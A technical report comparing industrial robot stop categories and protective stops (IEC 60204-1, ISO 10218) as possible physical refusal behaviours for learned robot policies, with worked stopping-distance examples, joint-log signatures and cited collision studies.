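# Industrial robot stop categories and protective stops as models for refusal by learned robot policies

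## Stop functions, learned robot policies and refusal

An industrial robot stops when a job ends, when someone opens the gate of its cell, when its controller finds a fault, or when an operator presses the emergency stop. Machinery standards define how a machine may come to rest and whether its motors keep their power afterwards. A robot controlled by a neural network has one more reason to stop, because someone can give it a task that it should not carry out. Refusal here means a defined physical behaviour by which a robot declines such a task. Unlike a chatbot, which can decline in words, a robot arm that is already moving has to decline through its motion, and it ends up in some pose, with its motors on or off and perhaps with something in its gripper. The stops in the standards are the obvious candidates for this behaviour, but they differ in how well they would serve and in how they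 appear in the data recorded at the joints.

### The two standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, including lathes, packaging lines and robots. The edition relevant to robots is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), with a 2021 amendment. EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Estonian issue of the European version, includes that amendment.

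ISO 10218, a two-part standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers only industrial robots. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, sets requirements for the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, workpieces and safeguards. The third edition of Part 1 replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. Part 1 is a "type-C" standard, meaning one for a particular kind of machine, and its provisions take precedence where they differ from those of a more general standard. It also incorporates IEC 60204-1 by reference, so the general rules on stopping in that standard also apply to robots.

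The ISO standard covers automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulators with three or more axes, used in places where the public is not expected, such as factories, warehouses and laboratories. It excludes household robots, service robots among the public, medical robots and military robots. The scope of the older edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2011), added that its safety principles could also be used for non-industrial robots, but the 2025 scope omits this. The standard therefore applies directly to a learned policy controlling a warehouse arm, but is only a model for one controlling a robot in a kitchen.

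### Stop categories: how a machine stops

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by one thing: when, if ever, the actuators lose their power. (Actuators are the motors or other mechanisms that turn energy into motion.)

| Stop category | Power to the actuators during the stop | Power after standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Off |
| 1 | On, for braking under control | Off |
| 2 | On, for braking under control | On |

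The standard describes a category 0 stop as "uncontrolled". Schneider Electric, a maker of drives and controls, explains that the machine stops because its actuators lose electrical power, whereas in a controlled stop the power stays on while the machine slows down. For robot arms, the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, describes a category 0 stop in which each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop the arm continues along the path until it stands still. In the company's *Stop Categories* table, a category 2 stop also keeps to the trajectory.

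The category numbers are labels and do not rank the stops by quality or urgency. Schneider Electric's wording leaves the choice to the risk assessment and to what the machine has to do. Some suppliers are stricter. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown in danger but not category 2. The entry covers machines in general, and one cannot assume that its rule applies to robots, because ISO's 2020 draft of the new robot standard lists category 2 stopping functions among the points it revised.

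### Stop functions: why a machine stops

A stop category does not specify the stop's purpose, which ISO 10218-1 covers separately in a clause listing three stopping functions. A person starts an emergency stop to avert danger, typically by pressing the red button. A protective stop halts the robot to safeguard people and is usually triggered by a protective device such as a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening that a person interrupts by walking in. A normal stop is used in ordinary operation.

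European law also distinguishes stops by purpose. An annex in CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition of the robot standard, matches the standard's clauses to the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006. The directive's "normal stop", "operational stop" and "emergency stop" each correspond to a different set of clauses. The names do not all match, since the directive's "operational stop" corresponds to the standard's clause on the protective stop.

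Manufacturers' manuals blur the distinction between a stop's function (why the robot stops) and its category (how it stops). The Universal Robots glossary calls its category 0 stop "this protective stop" and reserves it for exceeded safety limits and faults in the safety-related control system. The distinction still matters because function and category can vary independently. An operator ending a shift and a light curtain detecting an arm could both lead to the same controlled braking, and an observer could not tell from the motion which had caused it.

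ISO's 2020 draft defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. For such functions, ISO 10218-1 refers to general standards that rate how reliably a control system must perform. The protective stop is a safety function with its own rules on category and restart. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports that the 2025 series calls for a safety function for the normal stop as well. Monitored standstill is a safety function that checks that a robot stays still while its drive power is on, and reacts if it moves. The 2011 edition called it a "safety-rated monitored stop".

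A refusal fits none of the three stop functions. If someone tells a laboratory arm to pour drain cleaner into a kettle while nobody is within reach, no protective device trips, nobody presses the emergency stop button, and the job has not ended. No clause heading in the 2025 edition mentions refusal or learned control. A robot that declined the task would be stopping for a reason the standard does not list, though it could stop in a way the standard already defines.

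### The matching functions in the drive

Each motor in the robot is connected to the controller through a drive, the electronics that supply the motor's current. IEC 61800-5-2, the product standard for drives with built-in safety functions, has its own names for the stops. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, pairs category 0 with safe torque off (STO), category 1 with safe stop 1 (SS1) and category 2 with safe stop 2 (SS2).

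Safe torque off prevents force-producing power from reaching the motor. Safe stop 1 brakes the motor in a controlled way and then switches to safe torque off. Safe stop 2 brakes it in the same way but, according to Motion Control Tips, then switches to a fourth function, safe operating stop (SOS), which monitors whether the stationary motor moves outside a set range. The motor remains in closed-loop operation during SOS, according to the trade article *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2*, so the drive holds the joint in place by correcting any difference between the measured and target positions.

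Removing power from a motor does not require disconnecting its drive from the supply. Safe torque off removes the motor's torque while the drive stays connected, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that a category 0 stop therefore needs no external contactors (heavy switches that disconnect the supply). The electronics stay live, so a joint can in principle keep reporting its position after its motor loses torque. *Definitions* also warns that safe torque off helps prevent an unintended start but is not a means of stopping a motor. A moving axis coasts, and the machine may need separate brakes where gravity or another outside force acts on the axis.

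Not all makers pair stop categories with stop functions as Pilz does. Universal Robots describes its category 2 stops as SS1 or SS2, although Pilz's table puts SS1 in category 1. Anyone who finds "SS1" in a manual or log should check whether that maker's robot cuts the power after stopping.

### How a learned policy produces motion

A conventional industrial robot runs a program that someone has written or taught point by point. Refusal is hardly an issue for it, because it has only the tasks in that program. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motion commands, and an operator can type any instruction.

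In each cycle, the policy receives the latest images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint or gripper readings. It outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of motion commands. Each command might specify a small gripper displacement and whether the gripper should be open or closed. A conventional controller converts the commands into joint motion, and the drives supply current to the motors. Once the robot has executed all or part of the chunk, the policy receives new images and outputs the next chunk. The cycle itself has no step for deciding whether the task should go ahead.

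Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, attribute these policies' inability to refuse to the way they are trained. Engineers mostly use behaviour cloning, which means recording people performing tasks and training the network to reproduce the recorded action for each input. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines delete the steps in which the robot does not move. The training data therefore contain no sample in which the right output is to stay still, and the network produces an action chunk for any input, including a speech-recognition result lost in transmission, a sentence from a nearby conversation, or a request for an object that is not there. In simulation, none of the six policies that Jang and colleagues tested held still when the instruction was an empty string.

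Ordinary evaluation hides the gap because the usual score is the share of runs in which the robot completes the instructed task. A robot that stands still, one that tries and fails, and one that completes a different task all score zero. Jang and colleagues conclude that a robot should explicitly represent what it is about to do and whether to start now, instead of leaving this implicit in the network's weights. Their experiments do not directly test this design principle, but the account of the training data behind it is hard to dispute.

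The policy has no training examples of declining and no output that means "declined", and adding one would not supply the other. Its closest output is a hold command, which asks for zero motion while the motors stay powered. Fine-tuning can teach a policy to output this command, but a robot also commands zero motion while it waits for a gripper to close or for the next instruction, so the command does not distinguish refusal from waiting. A hold command resembles the end of a category 2 stop, since the arm is still and the power is on, but it comes from the same network whose decisions are in doubt and has no reliability rating. The drive functions act below the policy and take effect whatever it outputs.

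### Five tests for a refusal

The standards do not define refusal, so this report proposes the five criteria below for comparing the stops. They do not come from any standard or paper.

1. The task does not advance.
2. Nothing gets worse for people, for the load or for the robot.
3. The behaviour is available from the state the robot is in.
4. Normal work can resume by a known step.
5. The log identifies the behaviour as a refusal.

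Standing still is not always enough to keep a robot from advancing a task. If an arm freezes after tilting a bottle of drain cleaner over a kettle, it keeps pouring. Stopping distance also matters, because a robot holding a blade or a hot pan carries it through that distance.

To meet the demand that nothing gets worse, a stop must avoid harmful side effects. Cutting power is the surest way to stop the motors from driving the robot, but an unpowered joint may sag and an unpowered gripper may drop what it holds. Whether this happens depends on the brakes and the gripper design, so the same stop can meet the demand on one robot but not on another.

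Availability, meaning whether the robot can refuse at any point in a task, is easy to overlook because people tend to picture refusal before the robot starts. A policy may receive a bad instruction while the robot is at rest, but a camera may also show halfway through a task that the box contains a live animal. A refusal behaviour that works only from rest can't handle a problem discovered mid-task. A two-legged robot in mid-stride has even fewer options.

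If a robot needs a technician to restart it after every refusal, the delays will lead someone to switch the refusals off. If it resumes by itself a second later, it has not refused anything. A known option between these is for the robot to wait until a person acknowledges the stop or gives a new instruction, and to respond in a way specified in advance.

A log that separates refusals from faults and ordinary pauses matters most to people who were not present, such as investigators, insurers and developers who collect failure cases, because they often have only the recording.

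### Joint logs and stopping distance

A joint log is a set of time series for each joint. Commanded position and velocity are the controller's targets for the joint. Measured position and velocity usually come from an encoder, a sensor on the motor or joint. Motor current is roughly proportional to the motor's torque, so it indicates how hard the motor is working even when the joint is still. Status signals are flags such as "drive enabled", "brake applied" or "safety stop active". Robots differ in which of these they record and how often.

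The position and current channels in a joint log mostly help identify the category of a stop, which concerns power: whether the motor braked the joint and whether it still carries current afterwards. The function of the stop, meaning the reason for it, has no distinct effect on position or current. It can appear only in a status signal, if the manufacturer has provided one. A joint log also does not normally contain the instruction or images that the policy received.

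How far a joint travels after a stop begins follows from school mechanics. Let v be its speed, t the reaction time between the trigger and the start of braking, and a the deceleration, which the formula takes to be constant. During the reaction time the joint covers v × t. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

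Real joints do not decelerate at a constant rate, and their stopping time and distance vary with payload and pose. ISO 10218-1 therefore has a binding annex on measuring both, and it describes safety functions that limit each. The constant-deceleration formula is still good enough for comparing types of stop.

A single joint with invented numbers serves as the example for all the stops. It turns about a horizontal axis, so gravity pulls on the arm and its load throughout, and the gripper is 0.8 m from the axis. When the stop begins, the joint is turning at 1 rad/s, about 57 degrees per second, and the gripper is moving at 0.8 m/s. The reaction time is 0.1 s, the deceleration under controlled braking is 5 rad/s², and the log records 100 samples per second.

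The joint turns 0.1 rad before braking starts and another 0.1 rad while it brakes, for a total of 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees). The gripper travels 16 cm. The whole event lasts 0.3 s and covers about 30 log samples. At 2 rad/s, the rotation before braking doubles to 0.2 rad and the rotation during braking quadruples to 0.4 rad, so the joint turns three times as far before it stops.

When a learned policy controls the arm, the 0.1 s reaction time is more doubtful than the braking estimate, because it applies only if something can interrupt the arm at once. If the controller instead finishes a chunk of actions that has half a second left to run, and the joint keeps its speed, the joint turns 0.5 rad before braking begins and 0.6 rad in total. The gripper then travels 48 cm, and a stronger brake could shorten that by at most 8 cm.

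## Category 0: cutting power to the arm

Once a controller or safety relay cuts power to the motors in a category 0 stop, momentum, gravity, friction and the joint brakes determine how the arm comes to rest, and software can no longer influence it.

Industrial arms usually have spring-applied brakes. While the robot runs, an electromagnet in each joint holds the brake open against springs. When the magnet loses its current, the springs press the friction surfaces together, so a power failure closes the brake by design. However, the magnetic field takes time to decay and the moving parts take time to touch. Until then, neither the motor nor the brake acts on the joint.

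There is also a delay before the gap. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers, counts signal transmission, processing in the controller and the switching of relays, contactors and brake-lifting devices as reaction time. It describes the total as almost constant for a given robot. The motors may still be driving the arm for part of this time. According to ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for its IRB 1090 arm, an axis that is accelerating when the stop begins keeps accelerating during the delay.

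### The falling joint

If the joint in the running example is lowering its load at 1 rad/s when the motor loses torque, gravity accelerates it at 4 rad/s² for the 50 ms before the brake engages. In that time its speed rises to 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 rad/s and it turns 1 × 0.05 + ½ × 4 × 0.05² = 0.055 rad. The brake then slows it at 10 rad/s², net of gravity. The joint stops after 0.12 s of braking, having turned another 1.2²/(2 × 10) = 0.072 rad.

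The whole stop takes 0.17 s, during which the arm turns 0.127 rad (about 7 degrees) and the gripper travels 10 cm. These figures start from the loss of torque, so every 10 ms of delay before that adds 0.01 rad.

The joint stops in half the distance when it is raising its load rather than lowering it. On the way down, the brake has to supply 14 rad/s² to achieve a net deceleration of 10 rad/s², because gravity works against it. On the way up, gravity slows the joint to 0.8 rad/s before the brake engages, and the two then act together at 18 rad/s², stopping the joint within 0.063 rad.

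### Leaving the path

The controller has to coordinate several joints continuously to move a tool in a straight line. A category 0 stop ends that coordination. The joints have different speeds, loads and brakes, so they stop at different times, and the tool can leave its path.

ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 760, a large palletising robot, illustrates how much the joints differ. ABB ran the tests at maximum speed, load and reach, moving one axis at a time.

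| Axis | Category 0 stop | Mains power failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9° in 0.75 s | 37.8° in 0.80 s |
| 2 | 20.4° in 0.47 s | 24.3° in 0.49 s |
| 3 | 21.5° in 0.48 s | 27.0° in 0.54 s |

Axis 1 takes over a quarter of a second longer to stop than the other two axes, so if all three lost power at full speed, the arm would keep swinging about its base after the other two had stopped. At a reach of 3.2 m, a swing of 32.9 degrees covers an arc of about 1.8 m. The robot travels a few degrees further after a mains failure than in a deliberate category 0 stop, perhaps because the controller has to detect the failure first.

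A forced stop in one joint can also disturb another. According to Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions*, joints 2 and 3 of the company's arms turn about parallel axes, so the shock of a forced stop in one may make the other slip. Doosan measures the resulting deviation as well.

Small differences in how far the joints turn matter when the gripper is close to a surface. Suppose a gripper moves level above a table because the shoulder lowers it while the elbow raises it by the same amount. If the shoulder turns 0.05 rad further than the elbow compensates for, a gripper 0.8 m out from the shoulder drops 4 cm, enough to push a blade it is holding into the table or into a hand resting there.

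### What holds the arm and its load

Once the brakes have closed, a raised arm should stay up, though it may settle a little. ABB's *Product specification* (2020) for the single-arm IRB 14050 gives category 0 stopping distances of 23 to 26 degrees and stopping times of 0.37 to 0.40 s, and states that axes 4, 5 and 6 may move slightly afterwards because of gravity and inertia.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 with its predecessor and found a new obligation to keep the arm in a safe position if the power fails, together with explicit treatment of gravity and stored energy. The 2025 edition has separate clauses on position holding, power loss or change, and movement without drive power. In the European edition of ISO (2025), the annex on the Machinery Directive links failure of the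 power supply to the clause on start and restart interlocks, which prevent a machine from starting unintentionally.

The following details come from two descriptions of the drafts, and the published wording may differ. Nelson Shea (2022), in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, lists a required method for testing the brakes and oversizing factors of 1.25 for static loads and 1.1 for dynamic loads. She rates the monitoring of position holding at Performance Level d, the second highest of five reliability grades. KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standardisation, explains in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* that these clauses address the risk of a power failure and gravity together moving the arm unexpectedly. The drafts therefore called for a safety function to check position holding where safety requires it, and for a way to lock the robot in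 its unpowered position.

A suspended load adds to the weight the brakes must hold. According to Nelson Shea's summary of the draft of Part 2, the position-holding clause also applies to any extra axis, such as a lift, that carries the robot or its payload. Closed brakes do not stop a load from swinging on a hook or cable.

Whether the gripper keeps its hold after a Category 0 stop depends on its design and wiring. A spring-closed gripper, or one with a self-locking screw, maintains its grip without power. An electric gripper that relies on motor torque may loosen, and a vacuum cup holds only while the vacuum lasts. An integrator can also give the gripper a separate power supply that the stop doesn't cut. If the arm has just lifted an open bottle of drain cleaner over a kettle, a stop that loosens the grip could cause the spill it was meant to prevent.

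When the arm has pinned someone, closed brakes make it harder to free them. *Emergency safety information*, a robot manual, tells rescuers to press an emergency stop, then hold down a button that releases the brake of one axis and move the arm by hand. Before releasing the brake, they must make sure that the arm's weight will not press harder on the trapped person, because a released axis may move very fast and unexpectedly.

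### Arms without brakes

All of this assumes that each joint has a brake. Robot-learning laboratories often use inexpensive arms built from small servos, which may not have holding brakes. Without a brake, a joint that loses torque coasts, as Schneider Electric warns of drives in general, and gravity can keep a raised joint moving.

In the running example, an unbraked joint with no friction would keep accelerating at 4 rad/s². After half a second it would have turned 1 rad and reached 3 rad/s, with the gripper moving at 2.4 m/s. Gear friction slows a real arm and may hold a light one in place. A heavier or outstretched arm falls until it hits the table or a mechanical stop.

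A person can easily check whether an arm has brakes by supporting it by hand, switching off the torque and feeling whether it drops. If it does, cutting the power will drop the arm, so refusing a task safely requires another behaviour or a modified arm.

### How makers measure and publish the stop

Manufacturers report a stopping time and a stopping distance. Integrators, the firms that build the robot into a working installation, need both figures to decide how far from the arm a light curtain must be.

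DGUV explains that under the 2011 edition, a manufacturer had to publish both figures for the three axes with the largest reach. The category 0 values applied at maximum load, speed and extension. To measure them, a tester moves the axis at the required speed, triggers the stop and records the motion until it ends. Some controllers have a trace function that records and displays the motion. Otherwise the tester can use an external laser device, or a light barrier and a measuring tape. DGUV regards the published values as standard values that the integrator must check on the actual installation.

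The brakes are part of the reason. Their temperature, wear and dirt affect the braking distance in a category 0 stop, as do load, speed and pose. The figures in *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop*, from the manual for Yaskawa's MH24 robot, are means from tests and simulation, so some stops will exceed them. Yaskawa adds that wear varies with the number of category 0 stops and recommends checking the coast-down path once a year.

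In the running example, if wear reduces the brake's own contribution from 14 to 9 rad/s², the net deceleration halves to 5 rad/s² and the stop lengthens from 0.127 to 0.199 rad.

The 2025 edition moved the rules for measuring stops from Annex B to Annex H. Hartmann and colleagues report that Annex H now applies only to robots without safety functions that limit stopping time or distance. It requires data at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and extension, and also covers category 2 stops. A robot with the limiting functions can react when a stop exceeds a set limit, which is more useful to an integrator than a table measured on a new machine.

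### What the log records

At 100 samples per second, the stop in the running example lasts about 17 samples. The last column gives the position the joint would have reached if the command had continued at 1 rad/s.

| Time after power cut | Motor current | Joint speed | Angle turned | Angle if command continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Falls to zero | 1.0 rad/s | 0 rad | 0 rad |
| 0.05 s | Zero | 1.2 rad/s | 0.055 rad | 0.05 rad |
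| 0.10 s | Zero | 0.7 rad/s | 0.103 rad | 0.10 rad |
| 0.17 s | Zero | 0 | 0.127 rad | 0.17 rad |

The clearest sign of a category 0 stop is zero current in a joint that is still moving. The joint's speed also rises for about five samples before it falls, but only if gravity is pulling the joint in the direction it is moving. The gap between measured and commanded position depends on the controller. If the command continues, the joint first runs slightly ahead of it and then drops behind. If the controller freezes the command at the moment of the stop, the gap grows to the full 0.127 rad.

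After a Category 0 stop, the motor current stays at zero. If the joint still supports a load, a brake is holding it, and the joint may sag slightly without any change in current or command. On an arm without brakes, the joint keeps falling at zero current until it stops abruptly, which indicates an impact.

Cutting power may end the recording before the arm stops. Safe torque off leaves the drive's electronics powered, but a mains failure may not. If an inexpensive servo powers its motor and encoder from one supply, cutting that supply ends the log while the joint is still moving at speed.

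### Category 0 as a refusal

The strongest reason to use a category 0 stop for refusal is that it does not depend on the policy, although another component or a person must decide that the task should not go ahead. It also does not depend on the drive's braking control. DGUV notes that the electronics needed for a controlled stop could fail during the stop and let the drive coast or even accelerate. It considers this unlikely, but category 0 avoids the problem, and DGUV rates it as suitable for safety functions without further measures.

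Without torque, the motors cannot advance the task, but gravity can, as with the tilted bottle. The stop can be used from any pose and at any speed, unless the robot needs power to balance, as a legged robot does.

A category 0 stop may do no harm if the arm has sound brakes, the gripper holds without power and the space around the tool is clear. If any of these conditions is missing, the stop can let the arm fall, drop the load or sweep the tool into something beside its path. The motors cannot correct such an error while it is happening because their power has been cut.

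Stopping on the brakes for every refusal would also wear them more than stopping only for rare emergencies, and DGUV warns that this wear impairs safety. A robot that declines two requests an hour over two eight-hour shifts would make 8,000 such stops in a year of 250 working days, if it were moving each time. ABB's product brochure *SafeMove* advertises supervised standstill as saving cycle time and wear on contactors and brakes compared with switching the motors off. The brochure is a sales document and gives no figures, but DGUV's engineering argument supports its claim about brakes.

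Work can resume by a known procedure after a person or system restores power and releases the brakes. A conventional program must then bring the tool back to the path it left, but a learned policy can start from wherever the arm came to rest, unless that pose is unlike any in its training data. The controller should discard the rest of the old action chunk, because the policy computed those commands for a different pose.

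Category 0 is the hardest stop to recognize as a refusal, because a fault, an emergency stop and a refusal can all leave zero current, a short fall and a closed brake. Universal Robots reserves category 0 for exceeded safety limits and control faults, so a technician who saw this pattern in the log of one of its arms would start looking for a defect. Only a separate status signal, recorded when the refusal is triggered, could prevent that.

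## Category 1: braking under control, then cutting power

In a category 1 stop, the controller lowers each joint's speed target to zero, and the drives supply the current the joints need to follow it. Once the joints are still, the holding brakes close and the drives remove the torque.

Some manufacturers prefer category 1 to category 0 for most purposes. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joint brakes are meant to hold the arm's pose without drive power, not to slow it down, and recommends safe stop 1 unless category 0 is necessary. ABB's *Product manual* (2023) for the CRB 15000, an arm for work beside people, prescribes category 1 for nearly all safety functions. It reserves category 0 for technical faults and for an arm that moves when it should be standing still. ABB prefers category 1 because motor braking starts without delay and the stopping distance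 is repeatable, since brake friction does not affect it.

### The same joint, braked by its motor

The joint in the running example is lowering its load at 1 rad/s when its motor starts to brake at 5 rad/s². It stops after 1/5 = 0.2 s, having turned 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 rad, and the gripper travels 8 cm. In the category 0 stop, the joint stopped 0.17 s after losing torque, having turned 0.127 rad. It turned farther in less time because it sped up before its brake engaged, while the powered joint slows from the start. If the joint is raising its load, the category 0 stop is shorter in both time and distance because gravity helps the brake.

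On some real arms, a category 1 stop takes longer and covers more distance than a category 0 stop. In ABB's tests of the IRB 760, axis 1 took 54.3 degrees and 1.19 s to stop in category 1, against 32.9 degrees and 0.75 s in category 0. Axes 2 and 3 also turned about twice as far in category 1 as in category 0. If deceleration was constant, both results for axis 1 imply a starting speed of about 90 degrees per second, so the deceleration was about a third lower in category 1. An older ABB manual may explain the shorter category 0 stops. On the controller it describes, the motors work as generators and help the brakes stop the arm. In the running example, the brake alone stops the arm in category 0.

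The configured deceleration, not the stop category, therefore determines how far an arm travels before it stops. An integrator who assumes that a controlled stop is short could place a light curtain too close to the arm.

### When the power goes off

A controller can cut the power after a fixed time or when it detects that the arm is still. ABB's *Product manual* (2018) for the IRC5 controller describes cutting the power after about one second. *Glossaries*, an appendix to the manual of the Elite EC66 arm, describes cutting it after one second or at standstill, and Universal Robots describes cutting it at standstill.

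The difference matters when the braking fails. SEW-Eurodrive, a maker of drives, offers both variants. Its *SS1-t* cuts the torque when a timer runs out and does not monitor the braking. Its *SS1-r* monitors the deceleration and cuts the torque at standstill, or earlier if the joint deviates from the permitted ramp. Suppose the example joint fails to brake and keeps turning at 1 rad/s. With a one-second timer, it turns 1 rad before the timer cuts the torque and another 0.127 rad while the brake stops it, so the gripper travels 90 cm. A monitor that detects the fault after 50 ms limits the total to 0.177 rad, or 14 cm.

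A shorter timer would also help, but it has to allow for the longest legitimate stop. Otherwise, whenever the robot carries a heavy load, the timer will cut power before braking finishes, and the controlled stop will end as a category 0 stop.

In some category 1 stops, the safety rating covers only the final power cut, so the braking before it is not guaranteed. In the function that Schneider Electric's *SS1* describes, the ordinary, non-safety controller produces the braking ramp. With ramp monitoring off, the drive may even accelerate until the timer cuts the torque. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* warns that controlled braking does not work as defined during a power outage or after an error, so the machine builder has to add a safety-rated switch with a delay.

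Robot makers often build in a fallback in case controlled braking fails. According to Epson's *Safe Stop 1 (SS1)*, the company's robots cut the torque at once if the tool decelerates abnormally, or if it is still moving faster than 1 mm/s after a set time. Robots from Doosan Robotics also switch to safe torque off if they do not decelerate as expected.

If the example joint loses motor torque just as its brake starts to close, it falls freely for 50 ms and takes another 20 ms to stop. It sags by 0.007 rad, or 6 mm at the gripper. A controller avoids this by keeping the motor on until the brake has closed.

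### On the planned path or off it

As the robot brakes, the controller can keep the tool on its planned path or let each joint stop as fast as it can. To stay on the path, all joints must slow down in proportion, so the joint that needs the most time determines how long the stop takes.

For example, an arm's shoulder might be turning at 1 rad/s and its elbow at 0.5 rad/s, with both joints able to brake at 5 rad/s². If the arm brakes along its planned path, both joints stop together after 0.2 s and the elbow turns 0.05 rad. If each joint instead brakes as hard as it can, the elbow stops after 0.1 s, having turned 0.025 rad. With the gripper 0.4 m from the elbow, it ends up 1 cm from where it would have stopped on the path.

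SEW-Eurodrive's *Enable type and stop function* describes both off-path and on-path stops. In the plain emergency stop, each drive brakes its own axis without a common speed profile, which can jam the mechanics in one operating mode. In the "true-to-path" stop, the robot decelerates along the programmed path. ABB recommends the off-path version for arms that protect people by limiting contact force, because it stops as fast as possible. For another of its arms, ABB notes that the tool still tends to stray less from the path than in category 0, because the motors still control each joint.

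### The log signature

The table shows the example joint during a stop with a one-second timer. Times start when braking begins, and motor current is a multiple of the current needed to hold the load still, ignoring friction.

| Time | Motor current | Joint speed | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 0 s | 1 | 1.0 rad/s | 0 rad |
| 0 to 0.2 s | 2.25 | Falls evenly to 0 | Rises to 0.1 rad |
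| 0.2 to 1 s | 1 | 0 | 0.1 rad |
| After 1 s | 0 | 0 | 0.1 rad |

When a joint brakes while lowering its load, the motor has to counter gravity (4 rad/s²) and decelerate the load (5 rad/s²), so it needs 9/4 = 2.25 times the holding current. When the joint is raising its load, gravity provides 4 of the 5 rad/s² of deceleration, so the motor needs only a quarter of the holding current, in the opposite direction.

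In a category 1 stop, the joint slows smoothly under current, and the current falls to zero only after the joint has stopped. The measured position stays close to the commanded position throughout, provided that the log records the braking command and not just the original plan. If the smooth slowdown breaks off and the current drops to zero while the joint is moving, the robot has probably fallen back to a category 0 stop.

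When a timer cuts the power, the joint first stands still under holding current for 0.8 s, or 80 samples. A recording that ends in this interval looks the same as a recording of a category 2 stop. On a robot that cuts power at standstill, the interval may last only a few samples.

### Three arms and a soft skin

In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) measured how the choice of stop affects what happens after an arm hits something. They recorded 2,250 collisions between a force sensor and three arms: the Universal Robots UR10e and the KUKA iiwa, both designed to work beside people, and the KUKA Cybertech, an industrial arm weighing about 255 kg. The sensor imitated the back of a hand. In some runs it was fixed, so the arm could trap it, and in others it sat on a 5.3 kg sliding mass that the arm could push away.

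In many of the runs, a soft, air-filled skin covered the contact point, and pressure sensors inside it could trigger a stop when something pressed on it. Other runs used the same skin only as padding, or no skin. The table gives the average change in peak force against the fixed sensor, relative to the same arm without skin.

| Arm | What the skin did | Change in peak force |
|---|---|---|
| UR10e | Padding only | −6% |
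| UR10e | Category 2 ("safeguard stop") | −10% |
| UR10e | Category 1, on path ("emergency stop") | −56% |
| KUKA iiwa | Padding only | −26% |
| KUKA iiwa | Category 1 | −34% |
| KUKA iiwa | Category 1, on path | −35% |
| KUKA iiwa | Category 0 | −67% |

The UR10e figures come from its least restrictive safety preset. For the iiwa rows, the arm's own torque sensors could also trigger a category 1 stop.

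The two UR10e stops began equally fast, so the gap comes from what the arm did afterwards. It bounced back from the sensor after the category 2 stop, but after the category 1 stop its joints stayed where they were and it kept pressing. The lasting force still remained under the 140 N that ISO's specification for collaborative robots allows after the first half second. On the iiwa, staying on the path made almost no difference, but immediately cutting the torque halved the remaining force. This is probably because a motor following a braking ramp keeps pushing towards a target on the far side of the hand until its power is cut.

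With the iiwa's torque sensors off, category 0 stayed within the force limits at speeds of 0.4 to 0.45 m/s, while both kinds of category 1 did so only up to 0.2 or 0.25 m/s. The Cybertech data are limited because the team ran each condition only once to protect the heavy arm. At one location, category 1 produced less force than category 2 at low speeds but more above 0.3 m/s.

When the sensor could slide away, the type of stop made no measurable difference on any arm. The padding alone cut the peak force by 40 to 46 per cent.

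These comparisons reflect differences between products as much as between categories, since neither maker's category label determines how quickly the robot decelerates. They are still evidence against assuming that category 1 is gentler. A robot that declines a task while its gripper is pressing on someone's hand may do better to go limp, if its brakes and load allow it.

### The stops of a learned assembly system

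*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Jung and Kim, 2025) describes a learned system with several ways to stop. A Soma cube is a puzzle of seven pieces that form a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. A neural network, trained by trial and error, chooses where to place the next piece, and conventional software plans and executes the motion on a Doosan M0609 arm. A mask rules out placements that would collide, lack support or be out of reach. The mask has no rule about whether the robot should do the task at all.

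A person can stop the arm with a software command, the spoken Korean word for "stop" or a physical button that disconnects the power. The system also stops by itself when it senses an external force above 5 N. Oh and colleagues state that all these stops "execute within 100ms" and bring the robot to rest with deceleration limited to 2 m/s².

A gripper moving at 0.8 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² cannot stop in 100 ms, because it loses only 0.2 m/s in that time. It needs 0.4 s and travels 16 cm while braking. The 100 ms figure is more likely a reaction time, as it is also the length of the system's control cycle. In that case, the gripper travels another 8 cm before it starts to brake.

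But it cannot hold for the spoken command. Oh and colleagues report an average of 1.2 s for that stop, including deceleration, and the speech software works on one-second pieces of audio. At 0.8 m/s the arm would spend 0.8 s at full speed and 0.4 s braking, and the gripper would travel 80 cm. A button that disconnects the power at once cannot respect a deceleration limit either, because it triggers a category 0 stop. According to Doosan Robotics' *Doosan M0609*, the arm's built-in category 1 stop brakes all joints at maximum deceleration, so the limit of 2 m/s² presumably belongs to the team's own software.

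### Braking in the middle of an action chunk

The Soma system can leave braking to a conventional controller that has the whole path. A policy that outputs action chunks supplies only the next fraction of a second of motion, so its designers have to decide where the braking motion comes from.

A learned policy could brake the arm by outputting smaller and smaller commands. This requires another pass through the network and training examples of slowing down to refuse. Like a hold command, it also depends on the policy itself. Playing out the rest of the current action chunk would not brake the arm, because those commands continue the task. The controller can instead drop the chunk and brake each joint separately, which works without the policy but takes the arm off its path.

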